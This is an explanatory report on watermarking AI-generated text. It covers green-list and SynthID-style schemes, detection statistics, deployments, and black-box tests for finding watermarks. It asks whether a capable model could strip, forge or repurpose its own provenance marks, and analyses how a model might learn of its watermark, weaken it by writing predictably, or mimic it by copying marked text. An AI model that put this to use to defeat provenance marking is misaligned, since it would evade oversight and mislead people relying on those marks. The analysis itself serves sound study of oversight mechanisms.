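# Could a Capable AI Model Strip, Forge or Repurpose Its Own Provenance Markers?

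## How AI text is marked and how the marks are checked

Text watermarking builds a hidden pattern into the words an AI system writes, so that someone with the right key can later estimate whether that system was involved in writing a passage. The name comes from a papermaking practice that *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) traces to thirteenth-century Italy. The wire mesh of a papermaker's mould left thin places in the sheet that showed against the light, and papermakers soon used these as trademarks. Digital watermarks for music, film and photographs arrived in the 1990s. The first proposals for watermarking text from large language models date from 2022 and 2023. Google began marking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models to comply with a European Union rule that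 AI-generated text carry a machine-readable mark.

A provenance marker is anything attached to an output or built into it that indicates where the output came from, such as a watermark, signed data in a file, a byline, or a log entry. Developers adopted these markers largely to address human misuse, such as students handing in chatbot essays. But a sufficiently capable model might in principle strip the mark from its own output, put it on text it did not write, or use it to carry a message of its own. How far it could do these things depends on which part of the system produces the mark and who holds the key.

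### From probabilities to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can produce, and Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, puts the size of current vocabularies at around 250,000. At each position in a text, the neural network takes in all the tokens so far and puts out one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits *l* into probabilities that add up to one:

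p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i)

The sampler, an ordinary program separate from the network, then picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The cycle repeats for the next token.

The sampler can always take the most probable token ("greedy" decoding) or draw from only the most likely candidates (top-k and top-p sampling). A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. Unless decoding is greedy, the sampler also needs random numbers, which computers usually get from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. In Raschka's example, "today is cold and" could continue with "grey" or "overcast" about equally well. The sampler always picks "overcast" with one seed and "grey" with another, so whoever sets the seed can determine the choice without changing the network.

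All the watermarks now in commercial use act at this step. A developer can add one to an existing model without retraining it. Fernandez describes a few experimental methods that instead train the mark into the network.

A mark made this way needs the network to have more than one plausible next token. Entropy measures how open that choice is, and is usually calculated in bits as −Σ p log₂ p. If the network gives "grey" a probability of 0.50, "overcast" 0.30, "gloomy" 0.15 and "cloudy" 0.05, the entropy is about 1.65 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If the text so far is "the capital of Germany is", and "Berlin" has a probability of 0.999 and a single rival has 0.001, the entropy is only about 0.01 bits. The sampler will write "Berlin" with almost any seed, so that token can carry almost no evidence of the mark.

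### Three places to put a marker

A token-level watermark is a statistical pattern in the text's word choices. A secret number, called the watermark key, determines the pattern in advance. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, it remains when somebody copies the text into an email or a web page. Checking for the watermark requires the key or access to a service run by someone who has it.

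Files can also carry signed metadata, a small record stored alongside the content that gives its origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for this metadata. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes it as the same standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs use. The signer keeps one key private and publishes another, so any C2PA-aware tool can verify the record but only the signer can produce it. Tampering with the record breaks the signature, but the record can also be deleted, often by accident. OpenAI notes that such metadata can be lost when somebody uploads, downloads or resizes an image, or takes a screenshot. Copying text out of a file also leaves the metadata behind, which limits how useful C2PA is for prose.

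The simplest marker is a visible statement that an AI made something, such as a byline, a note at the end of a document, or a label on a picture. Readers can see whether the statement is there, but they cannot tell from it whether it is true, because any author can add or delete it. OpenAI tells users that they can get a visible OpenAI watermark on a generated image by asking for one in the prompt, and it distinguishes such labels from the embedded signals that software reads.

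Being able to check a signature does not let someone forge one. The usual token-level watermarking schemes, however, use the same secret key to mark text and to check it, so a developer who published the key to let everyone check for the watermark would also let everyone add it to other text. Fernandez calls a watermark that anyone could verify the ideal for AI-generated content, but adds that methods that are public, secure and robust at once are very rare.

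### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that most researchers learn first. It works as follows for each new token:

1. The network produces its logits as usual.
2. A hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking but repeatable number, takes the previous token and yields a seed. In a private version the watermark key enters here as well.
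3. A random number generator, started from that seed, splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and recomputes the probabilities.
5. The sampler draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

The seed depends on the preceding tokens, so the lists do too. A word that is green after "cold and" may be red after "dark and".

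The constant δ sets how strongly the model is pushed toward green tokens. At δ = 2, a value the paper uses, each green token's weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, its chance rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If "Berlin" has a 99.9 per cent chance and is red, while its one rival is green, its chance falls only to 99.3 per cent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose this soft version over a simpler, hard one that forbids red tokens, because the hard rule would sometimes prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

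Checking requires neither the network nor the prompt. The detector goes through the text token by token, rebuilds each green list from the token before, and counts how many tokens are green. Call that count G and the number of tokens T. Someone who writes without any knowledge of the lists will hit a green token with probability γ each time, so the expected count is γT and its variance is Tγ(1−γ). The test statistic expresses how far the actual count lies above the expected one, in standard deviations:

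z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance alone would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.12. If the detector counts 90, z = (90 − 50) / 6.12, or about 6.5.

Whether 6.5 is high enough depends on how many mistakes are acceptable. A false positive is an unmarked passage that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked passages it flags. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z > 4, which requires at least 75 green tokens in the 200-token example and gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At this threshold, a university that tested a million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 30. At a rate of 1 per cent, a common yardstick in this literature, it would flag 10,000.

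These figures are approximate because the z-test assumes that the green count follows a bell curve, which is accurate near the middle but less so far out in the tail. For 90 green tokens out of 200, the bell curve gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, while the exact binomial calculation gives a value some twenty times larger. Both are small enough that the verdict on this passage would be the same. The difference matters more to a platform that checks billions of items and therefore needs extremely low error rates, so one chapter of Fernandez's thesis replaces the approximation with exact tests. Repetition causes a more practical problem. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times contains fifty green tokens because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose counting each repeated pair only once.

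A high z is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that the text was produced without knowledge of the green-list rule. It does not establish that the model wrote the text, because a person or another program that knew the lists could produce the same count. Since the test guards only against coincidence, preventing such imitation depends entirely on keeping the key secret.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 marked passages of 200 tokens each with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance. The test at z > 4 caught 98.4 per cent of them, and caught every passage once the quarter with the lowest entropy was excluded. It typically missed passages in which the model had reproduced human-written text from its training data almost word for word, which left the sampler few plausible tokens to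 choose from.

The green-list test determines only whether the mark is present or absent. Engineers call a mark checked this way a zero-bit watermark. A multi-bit watermark carries a message, a string of ones and zeros that the detector reads back, and could for instance identify the owner of a document. Fernandez points out that a multi-bit scheme becomes a zero-bit one if the developer always embeds the same string and counts how many bits match. A text of a given length and entropy can hold only so much signal, so adding bits to the message makes the watermark less likely to survive edits.

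### Changing only the source of randomness

The green list raises the model's probabilities for some words in any given context, and a large δ degrades the writing. A second family of schemes avoids this by replacing only the random numbers that the sampler uses, which leaves the probabilities unchanged on average.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist then on leave at OpenAI, worked out the first of these in the autumn of 2022 but never published a paper on it. He recounts in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that his colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested the scheme at OpenAI, and that the company's leaders decided against deploying it, mostly because they feared customers would leave for a rival that did not watermark.

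In the scheme Fernandez describes, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the network's probability for that token. Suppose "grey" gets r = 0.9 and "overcast" gets 0.6. If both have probability 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the sampler picks "grey" because 0.81 is larger than 0.36. If the network instead gives "overcast" a probability of 0.9 and "grey" 0.1, the values become 0.57 for "overcast" and 0.35 for "grey", so the sampler picks "overcast" despite its lower r.

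If the r values are uniformly random, this formula selects each token with a probability of exactly p. Taking logarithms shows that the token with the largest r^(1/p) is the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. When r is uniform, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. The selected token is therefore the one whose event happens first, and the chance of that is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Since the rates are the token probabilities, they sum to one, and the chance equals p.

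To a reader without the key, a single choice looks like an ordinary draw. Someone with the key can recompute r for each token in the text and see that the values are unusually high. Each token scores −ln(1−r), which averages 1 in unmarked text, so an unmarked text of T tokens totals about T. In marked text the expected total is at least T + 0.645·H, where H is the entropy of the text. The minimum expected difference therefore shrinks as entropy falls, and when H is zero, marked and unmarked text can have the same expected score.

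Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, belongs to the same family but replaces the single race with a knockout tournament. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) describe the steps in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*. The system hashes the recent tokens and the secret key to produce a seed, then uses the seed to generate several scoring functions, one for each round. In the usual version, each function gives every token a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1, with equal probability. The sampler draws candidates from the network's probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher first score advances in round one, the second score decides round two, and so on, with ties broken at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

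Raschka works through an example tournament with eight candidates and three rounds. Each word has one score per round: "grey" has 1, 0, 1; "overcast" has 0, 1, 0; "gloomy" has 0, 0, 1; and "cloudy" has 1, 0, 0. In the first round, "cloudy" ties with "grey" and advances on a coin toss, "grey" beats "overcast", "overcast" wins a tie with "gloomy", and "grey" meets another copy of itself. In the second round, "grey" wins a tie with "cloudy", and "overcast" beats the other "grey". "Grey" wins the final 1 to 0 on the third score. Google's published tests used thirty rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates for each token if a program drew them all. The open-source version instead adjusts the model's scores for the whole vocabulary before drawing a token.

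To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores of its tokens. The simplest measure is the average score over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text averages 0.5, because the scores are coin tosses unrelated to what the author wrote. Marked text averages higher. According to a result that Omidi and colleagues use, the winner of a round has an expected score of (3 − C)/4, where C is the probability that two candidates drawn for that round are the same word. With the four weather words at their original probabilities, C is 0.365 and the expected first-round score is 0.66. With "Berlin" at 0.999, C is almost 1 because the candidates are nearly always the same word, and the expected score is about 0.5, as in unmarked text.

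Later rounds carry less signal than early ones, because the survivors are more and more often copies of a single word, but the plain average gives every round equal weight. A second, "Bayesian" measure weighs the scores by how probable they would be in marked and in unmarked text, which takes more computation. Omidi and colleagues report that in Google's experiments, SynthID-Text with this measure and thirty rounds caught 85 per cent of marked 400-token passages at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the best earlier method. The experiments used Gemma-7B to answer everyday questions. These figures are not comparable with the 98.4 per cent for the green list, which was tested on a different model and a different kind of text, and which shifts the model's probabilities, while this version of SynthID-Text does not.

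Descriptions of SynthID-Text can seem to contradict each other. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) describes the technique as adjusting the probability scores of tokens, whereas Anthropic insists that only the source of randomness changes. Both are right about the version that leaves quality intact. For one particular key and context, the tournament does favour some words over others. Across all keys and contexts the favours cancel, and each word appears as often as the network's probabilities prescribe. (SynthID-Text also has a "distortionary" variant, which gives up some of this neutrality for a stronger signal.)

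The distinction came up in a public dispute in August 2026, when the technology blogger John Gruber criticized Anthropic's watermark for adulterating the text. Aaronson replied that there was no original to adulterate, only "a cloud of probabilities" from which the sampler would have drawn at random anyway. That seems correct for this family of schemes, though Gruber's complaint would have been stronger against a green list.

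In all of these schemes, the number of preceding tokens used in the seed is a compromise between making the mark robust and avoiding bias in the writing. With a short window, editing one word disturbs the scores of only a few neighbours, so the mark survives edits better, but the same contexts recur often and the scheme favours the same words in them each time. A long window reduces this bias but makes the mark easier to damage by editing. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), which accompanied the open-source release, recommends a default window of five tokens, with twenty to thirty secret numbers as keys. It also warns developers to store the configuration privately, since others could otherwise replicate the mark.

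### What developers have deployed

Google was first, in May 2024, when Google DeepMind extended its SynthID watermark from images and audio to text in the Gemini app and website. Aaronson wrote in August 2026 that all of Gemini's text models now carry it. Google DeepMind says the mark works best on long, varied responses and less well on factual questions or requests to recite a Wordsworth poem. It also says that cropping or mild paraphrase leaves the mark mostly intact, but thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. The Decoder reports that, according to the company, three sentences can be enough for detection.

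Few people outside Google can check a text for the watermark. Aaronson complains that Google "heavily restricted" detection, so the watermark was of little use to his academic colleagues who wanted to know whether students were cheating. The public checks described in Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* are for images, videos and audio clips that users upload.

Anthropic followed on 14 August 2026 with what it calls a version of the SynthID-Text approach, and credits Aaronson's proposal as the origin of the family. It has not published its settings. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the text watermark covered nineteen models by December 2026: the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2, Opus 3 and Opus 4.5 to 5.5, Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5, and Haiku 4.5 and 5.5. It applies worldwide in Anthropic's own apps, its coding tool Claude Code and its programming interface,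 and for nearly all of these models also through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. For six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), Anthropic warns that text may not reliably carry the mark if someone changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from its default. One would expect this, because these settings control the sampler, where the mark is made.

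Claude's files also get C2PA credentials where the file type allows it, and anyone can check these with a free web tool. But the text detector is in private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and some companies that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. In August, Aaronson understood that anyone would be able to use the detector. Three months later, Stellman (2026) found in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not, though Anthropic plans to widen access.

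The limits Anthropic states follow from how the marking works. A very short passage contains too few word choices for a reliable signal. Factual text also leaves fewer choices open. For example, after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica". When Claude corrects the grammar of a human draft, only the few words it changed can carry the mark, which may not be detectable at all. A translation by Claude does carry the mark, because Claude chose every word. Light editing afterwards probably leaves some of the signal in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic gives neither a minimum length nor a false positive rate for its detector, so outsiders cannot yet quantify any of these limits.

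Experts differ somewhat on how well computer code can be watermarked. Anthropic expects code to hold less of the watermark than prose, because so much of it has to be exact, and says the mark lies mainly in free choices such as the wording of comments. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy, in its variable names, its spacing and the many equivalent ways of solving the same small problem. They can both be right, because a single line may offer very little choice, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate with a standard loop that sums a list, while a program of several thousand lines may still add up to a detectable signal. How long a program has to be needs to be measured, and the answer matters for AI agents because so much of what they write is code.

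A positive result indicates that Claude probably processed the text at some point, but it does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The watermark is in effect zero-bit, because it identifies no user, organisation or conversation. Aaronson has remarked that such a watermark could also record which model wrote the text and perhaps a few more bits. A negative result is even less informative, because the text may come from an unmarked model, come from another company's model with a different key, or be a thorough rewrite of Claude's output. Commercial AI detectors such as Pangram use no key and instead classify text by its style.

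Other companies have promised to mark text under the same European code of practice. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes Anthropic as the first major laboratory to implement the new requirement. The first of these schemes originated at OpenAI, which puts both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks on the images its products generate. OpenAI also offers a public web page and a programming interface for checking its provenance signals. In August 2026, Aaronson read OpenAI's statements as meaning that it planned to mark text too.

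## What a model can know about its watermark and what it controls

### Existence, algorithm and key

A model could have three pieces of information about the watermark in its own text: that the watermark exists, which algorithm produces it, and the key. Announcements by Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the open-source release of SynthID-Text have made the first two public for the large deployments. This information can reach a model through its training data or through its context, the text it processes while it writes. A user might paste in an announcement, or the model might find one with a search tool.

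Training data is a poor guide to whether the mark is present now, because it ends before a model's release and the developer can start marking later. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes one such case. In late September 2026, Anthropic's support page listed Claude Sonnet 5 as having no text watermark. By 8 November, it listed the model as marked, under the same name. The watermark acts only in the sampler, so presumably the same network, with the same weights (the numbers set in training), wrote unmarked text in September and marked text in November. If so, the model could learn of the change only by reading about it.

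A model can also know only part of the algorithm. Anthropic has not disclosed how many preceding tokens its sampler hashes, how it schedules its keys, or when it leaves a token unmarked, so a model that had read every public document would still know the method only in outline.

The network never receives the watermark key in ordinary operation. The key is not in the training text or the prompt, and the sampler uses it only after the network has produced its scores. The sampler then returns only the chosen token to the network.

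Anthropic compares the arrangement to a game of Monopoly in which the players, instead of rolling a die, read off the digits of pi from a randomly chosen starting point. A player may know that the rolls come from pi and still be unable to predict the next one, because the starting point is secret. (The analogy fails for a long game, since a patient opponent could search pi for the sequence of rolls so far. A well-made key has far too many possible values for that.)

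An agent might get a key some other way, for example if an operator left it in a configuration file the agent could read. That would be a failure of the operator's security, and any person with the same access could exploit it. Commercial text watermarks keep detection secret, but some designs do not. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) proposes a watermark whose detector anyone can run. A model with access to such a detector could check any passage, including its own, for the mark.

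### Undetectable watermarks

Without the key or a detector, a model could still try to work out from the text whether a watermark is present. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024; first appeared in 2023) defines a kind of watermark for which this is impossible in practice.

Their definition imagines a test D that can send prompts to a system and read the replies, choosing each prompt in the light of earlier answers. The system is either the original model or the same model with a watermark under a randomly chosen key k. At the end D outputs 1 or 0 as its verdict. D can be any efficient procedure, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter λ, which can be thought of as the length of the key. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such D,

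| Pr[D outputs 1 when querying the original] − Pr[D outputs 1 when querying the marked version] | ≤ negl(λ)

The term negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as λ grows. So no efficient test can noticeably distinguish marked replies from unmarked ones, and users therefore can't observe a loss of quality.

If a watermark is undetectable in this sense, the model that produces the text can't distinguish it from ordinary output any better than anyone else without the key. A neural network that writes and rereads text is itself an efficient procedure without the key. The model does compute the probabilities from which the sampler draws, but this gives it no advantage, because the definition already allows D to consult the original model's next-token probabilities. Greater capability would help only if it extended to breaking the underlying cryptography. For that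 cryptography, Christ and colleagues need to assume only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), and most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

This result limits only what a model can infer from text. A model under an undetectable watermark could still read the developer's announcement of it, and it could rewrite its output without knowing where the mark was.

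The scheme of Christ and colleagues avoids the bias that recurring contexts cause in schemes that take their seed from the last few tokens. The sampler generates text normally until the text contains so much entropy that its exact wording will almost certainly never occur again, then uses that wording as the seed for what follows. Every seed is new, so the choices look like fresh random draws. Because the watermark begins only after this initial stretch, the key holder is guaranteed to be able to detect it only in responses with "enough randomness".

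No company has announced a text watermark with this guarantee. Recent theoretical work also tends to offer practicality and provable undetectability in separate schemes. For example, *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme, tested on Llama and Mistral models, and a theoretical one with the formal guarantee.

Anthropic says that its pattern is undetectable to the reader, by which it means a human reader. It cites Google DeepMind's work, in which users gave marked and unmarked Gemini responses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at rates that did not differ significantly, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that people do not notice the mark, but a program that collects thousands of replies might detect it.

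### Finding a watermark from the outside

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues wrote such programs for *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024). They assumed a user who can send prompts and read replies but cannot see probabilities or change the temperature. Their tests cover three families of watermarking schemes.

To detect the green list, which belongs to the Red-Green family, the researchers had a model complete a short sentence, such as "I bought" followed by a repeated digit, with a random choice from four fruits. They collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations of ten openings and nine digits. An unmarked model may well prefer one fruit, but that preference should not depend much on whether the digits before it were threes or sevens. Under a green list, the preference changes with the digits, and in the same direction for all ten openings, because the same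 digits always produce the same list. The researchers then shuffled the grid of results 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce a pattern as consistent as the real one.

Fixed-Sampling schemes take their random numbers from a long secret list, starting each reply at a random place in it, and leave the model's probabilities unchanged. A list with 256 starting places can produce at most 256 different replies to one prompt. By Gloaguen and colleagues' formula, 1,000 replies would include only about 251 distinct ones, while an unmarked model with an open-ended prompt would give 1,000. With 2,048 starting places the figure is about 791, still easy to tell apart from 1,000.

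Cache-Augmented schemes record recent contexts and switch the watermark off when one recurs, to avoid repeating the same bias. This switching makes the schemes detectable. When a model is asked to choose between two fruits, how often it picks each one changes once the context is in the record, and 75 queries in each condition are often enough to show the change.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models. The Red-Green test worked in almost every setting, though on Qwen2-7B it missed the watermark in two of eight. The Fixed-Sampling test detected the watermark at both list lengths on every model. The cache test was less reliable, and for one scheme it succeeded in 56 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the settings. The researchers put the average cost of a test at under three dollars. Rotating among three keys, or turning the watermark off for every second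 query, did not hide it from the Red-Green test.

SynthID-Text came out after the first version of this work. The researchers then ran the Red-Green test on Gemma-7B with SynthID-Text, and the test detected that watermark too. The test works because SynthID-Text preserves the model's probabilities only on average across keys, while a company that deploys it uses one key or a few, so the watermark favours the same words in a given context from one query to the next.

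None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, and nobody had said that those services carried one. So in 2024 the tests had succeeded only on watermarks that the researchers had installed. The researchers also considered the scheme of Christ and colleagues but called it not yet practically viable. They built a rough variant of Aaronson's method that resembled this scheme, and its watermark was harder to find but weaker.

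In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried the published Red-Green test on Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model whose provider says it is watermarked. The test found no watermark in any of ten configurations, although it detected SynthID-Text on a small local model at comparable sample sizes.

Desyatirikov found one possible reason in the algorithm. SynthID-Text, like the Cache-Augmented schemes, leaves a token unmarked when its context has occurred before. The public code checks only for earlier occurrences in the reply. If a developer makes it check the prompt too, which takes a one-line change, a test that has the model copy digits from the prompt measures only unmarked tokens. When Desyatirikov made this change on the local model, the test no longer detected the watermark, though it was still active elsewhere in the text. Whether Anthropic's software works this way is unknown.

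The redesigned test has the model write a forty-digit number without spaces. The prompt shows the number only with spaces between the digits, so the context is new when the model writes it. Only the last digit varies. On Fable, the average share of the favourite fruit differed by 57 percentage points between the most and least favourable digits, after adjusting for each opening's own preference. The differences were 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, which were both unmarked at the time. The result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests and refused more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked local model reached 59 points on the same test, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of a watermark by itself.

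The better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had begun marking the older models. On the same prompts, with no refusals, Sonnet 5 rose from 12 points to 47, and its pattern across the nine digits closely matched Fable's (correlation 0.86). Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 showed similar patterns. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no effect, although Anthropic lists it as marked. Desyatirikov used the default sampler settings, so Anthropic's warning about non-default settings does not explain this.

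Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark with shared keys is the most plausible explanation for the shift on Fable. The change in Sonnet 5 makes that hard to dispute, because a built-in bias toward certain digits should not appear between September and November. The 2024 finding therefore still holds for the schemes it covered, but failing to detect a watermark on a commercial service is weak evidence that it has none.

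In *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) present TTP-Detect, a system that checks a passage for a watermark without the provider's key. It uses a second model to amplify possible traces of a watermark, then measures how well the passage fits with watermarked text. They report that it works across representative watermarking schemes and withstands a range of attacks.

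How much a model can learn about its own watermark depends a good deal on the number of queries it can make. The published Red-Green test needs 9,000 answers, and Desyatirikov's main run on Fable used 4,965. In a single conversation, a model sees one draw for each context and cannot check what else the sampler might have picked. An agent with paid access to its own model could run the test as any customer could. It would then know that a watermark probably exists, and perhaps how long the context window is, but it would not have the key. Gloaguen and colleagues can also estimate the window's length for the Red-Green family.

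### The probabilities and the draw

If a model has learned that its text carries a SynthID-type mark, it can act on the mark through its choice of words only by changing the probabilities its network assigns to possible next tokens. The sampler then draws a token using those probabilities. The network can determine which token the sampler draws only by making that token nearly certain.

The network can indirectly influence the draw, because its earlier words supply the seed and a different phrasing leads to different random numbers. Without the key, though, it cannot tell whether the new numbers will strengthen or weaken the mark. It can also copy marked text. *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking* (2025) describes how an unmarked model can produce a reply that appears marked, without knowing the key, by reusing stretches of marked text from its prompt.

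What the network controls directly is how open each choice is, and therefore how much evidence the choice can hold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues worked this out for the green list. They measure openness with a quantity they call spike entropy,

S(p, m) = Σ p_k / (1 + m·p_k)

where the p_k are the token probabilities and m is a constant that depends on the watermark's settings. It is lowest when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Their theorem puts a floor under the expected number of green tokens in a marked text of T tokens:

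expected green count ≥ T · S* · γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

Here γ is the green share of the vocabulary, α is e^δ, and S* is the average spike entropy of the text.

With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the constant m is 1.84 and the factor after S* is 0.711. If every token is forced, spike entropy is at its minimum, 0.352, and the floor is 0.711 × 0.352 = 0.25 green tokens for each token of text, the same rate as in unmarked writing. If every token is an even choice between two words, spike entropy is 0.520 and the floor rises to 0.37, or 74 green tokens in 200. In the paper's experiment, with γ = 0.5 and an average spike entropy of 0.807, the floor was 142 green tokens in 200, and the marked passages averaged almost 160.

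Ordinary text mixes free and forced tokens. Take a 200-token passage in which 70 tokens are even choices between two words and the other 130 are forced. The forced tokens will be green a quarter of the time. For the free ones a direct calculation gives 39 per cent, slightly above the theorem's floor. Together that makes about 60 green tokens, where chance alone would give 50, and

z = (60 − 50) / 6.12 ≈ 1.6

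Between five and six per cent of unmarked passages would score at least this high, so the result is useless as evidence of a watermark, even though the sampler applied one at every step. With the same 30 per cent share of green tokens, a text would need about 1,200 tokens to reach a z of 4.

A model that wrote very predictably would thus leave little for a detector to find, whether or not it meant to. A model that could deliberately set its own probabilities could partly control the strength of its watermark, but not its pattern. Two studies from 2026 provide evidence on how well models can set their own probabilities.

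### Asking a model for a distribution

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, were interested in simulated opinion surveys, where researchers treat each model reply as one random respondent. They mainly tested GPT-4o at temperature 1, making 200 separate calls for each task. When they asked for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 per cent. When they asked it to choose A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent, it chose A every time. The model switched to B when they swapped the two probabilities, so the instruction affected its choice but did not produce the requested mixture.

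Five other models had favourite numbers too, though some were far less rigid than others.

| Model | Most frequent answer | Share of calls | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4 also came fairly close on the 70/30 task, choosing the more likely option in 77 per cent of calls. The "cannot" in the paper's title therefore fits some of these models much better than others, and all of them have since had successors.

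The same models can describe a probability distribution that they fail to sample from. Error here is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and observed probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one draw at a time, including step-by-step reasoning and a worked sampling algorithm, gave average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. The algorithm failed because it needed a random starting number, and the numbers GPT-4o supplied were far from uniform. Asking instead for the probabilities, or for a whole list of example draws, reduced the error to 0.03.

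The lists are less random than they look, because the model put the items in nearly the same order on every call. It evidently composed a sequence with the right proportions instead of drawing items one at a time. This matters for watermarking because a model may be able to arrange a pattern deliberately across a passage even if it cannot make a good random choice at any single point in it.

Training is largely the cause. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers have released every stage, the average error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 at the end of post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Raising the temperature helps little. On some tasks the network's scores were so lopsided that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the API allows at most 2. Jang and colleagues make the same distinction as the previous pages, writing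 that "decoding supplies the randomness, the model supplies a calibrated conditional", and they argue that the model's part fails.

A uniform choice among 100 numbers has 6.6 bits of entropy, which is plenty for a watermark. If a model asked to choose at random always answers 47, its answer has almost no entropy and could carry practically no watermark. But this collapse is a failure to follow the instruction, and it involves answers of only a word or two. It does not show that a model could deliberately make its essays as predictable, or that the essays would be worth reading if it did.

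More training can correct much of the deficit. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, a biased coin that should land heads with a probability of 0.005. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model produced 64 answers to each prompt, and an answer received a positive reward if it appeared among the other 63 less often than the target distribution required, and a negative reward if it appeared too often. After training, the probability of heads was 0.041, which is far closer but still about eight times the target.

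The improvement partly carried over to tasks the model had not practised. On five families of distributions absent from the training, the median error fell from 0.589 to 0.376, after subtracting the error a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The best method without training, which chose the ideal temperature for each target, had a median error of 0.478. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. The main run took about one hour on a single GPU.

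So the inability that Jang and colleagues describe is not built into the architecture, and a developer could probably give a model finer control over its probabilities with little effort. It is much less certain that training on coins and dice would transfer to the thousands of word choices in a long document. Arabi and colleagues studied only finite sets of outcomes and left free-form text to future work.

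Even perfect control over its probabilities would not give a model control over the draw. Suppose a model can freely set the probabilities of "grey" and "overcast". Only the key determines which word the detector will score lower in that particular context, so a model that shifts probability from one word to the other without the key is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The model can still reduce its entropy, but its text would become less varied, and a reader might notice that well before the detector failed.

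### Marks made on instruction

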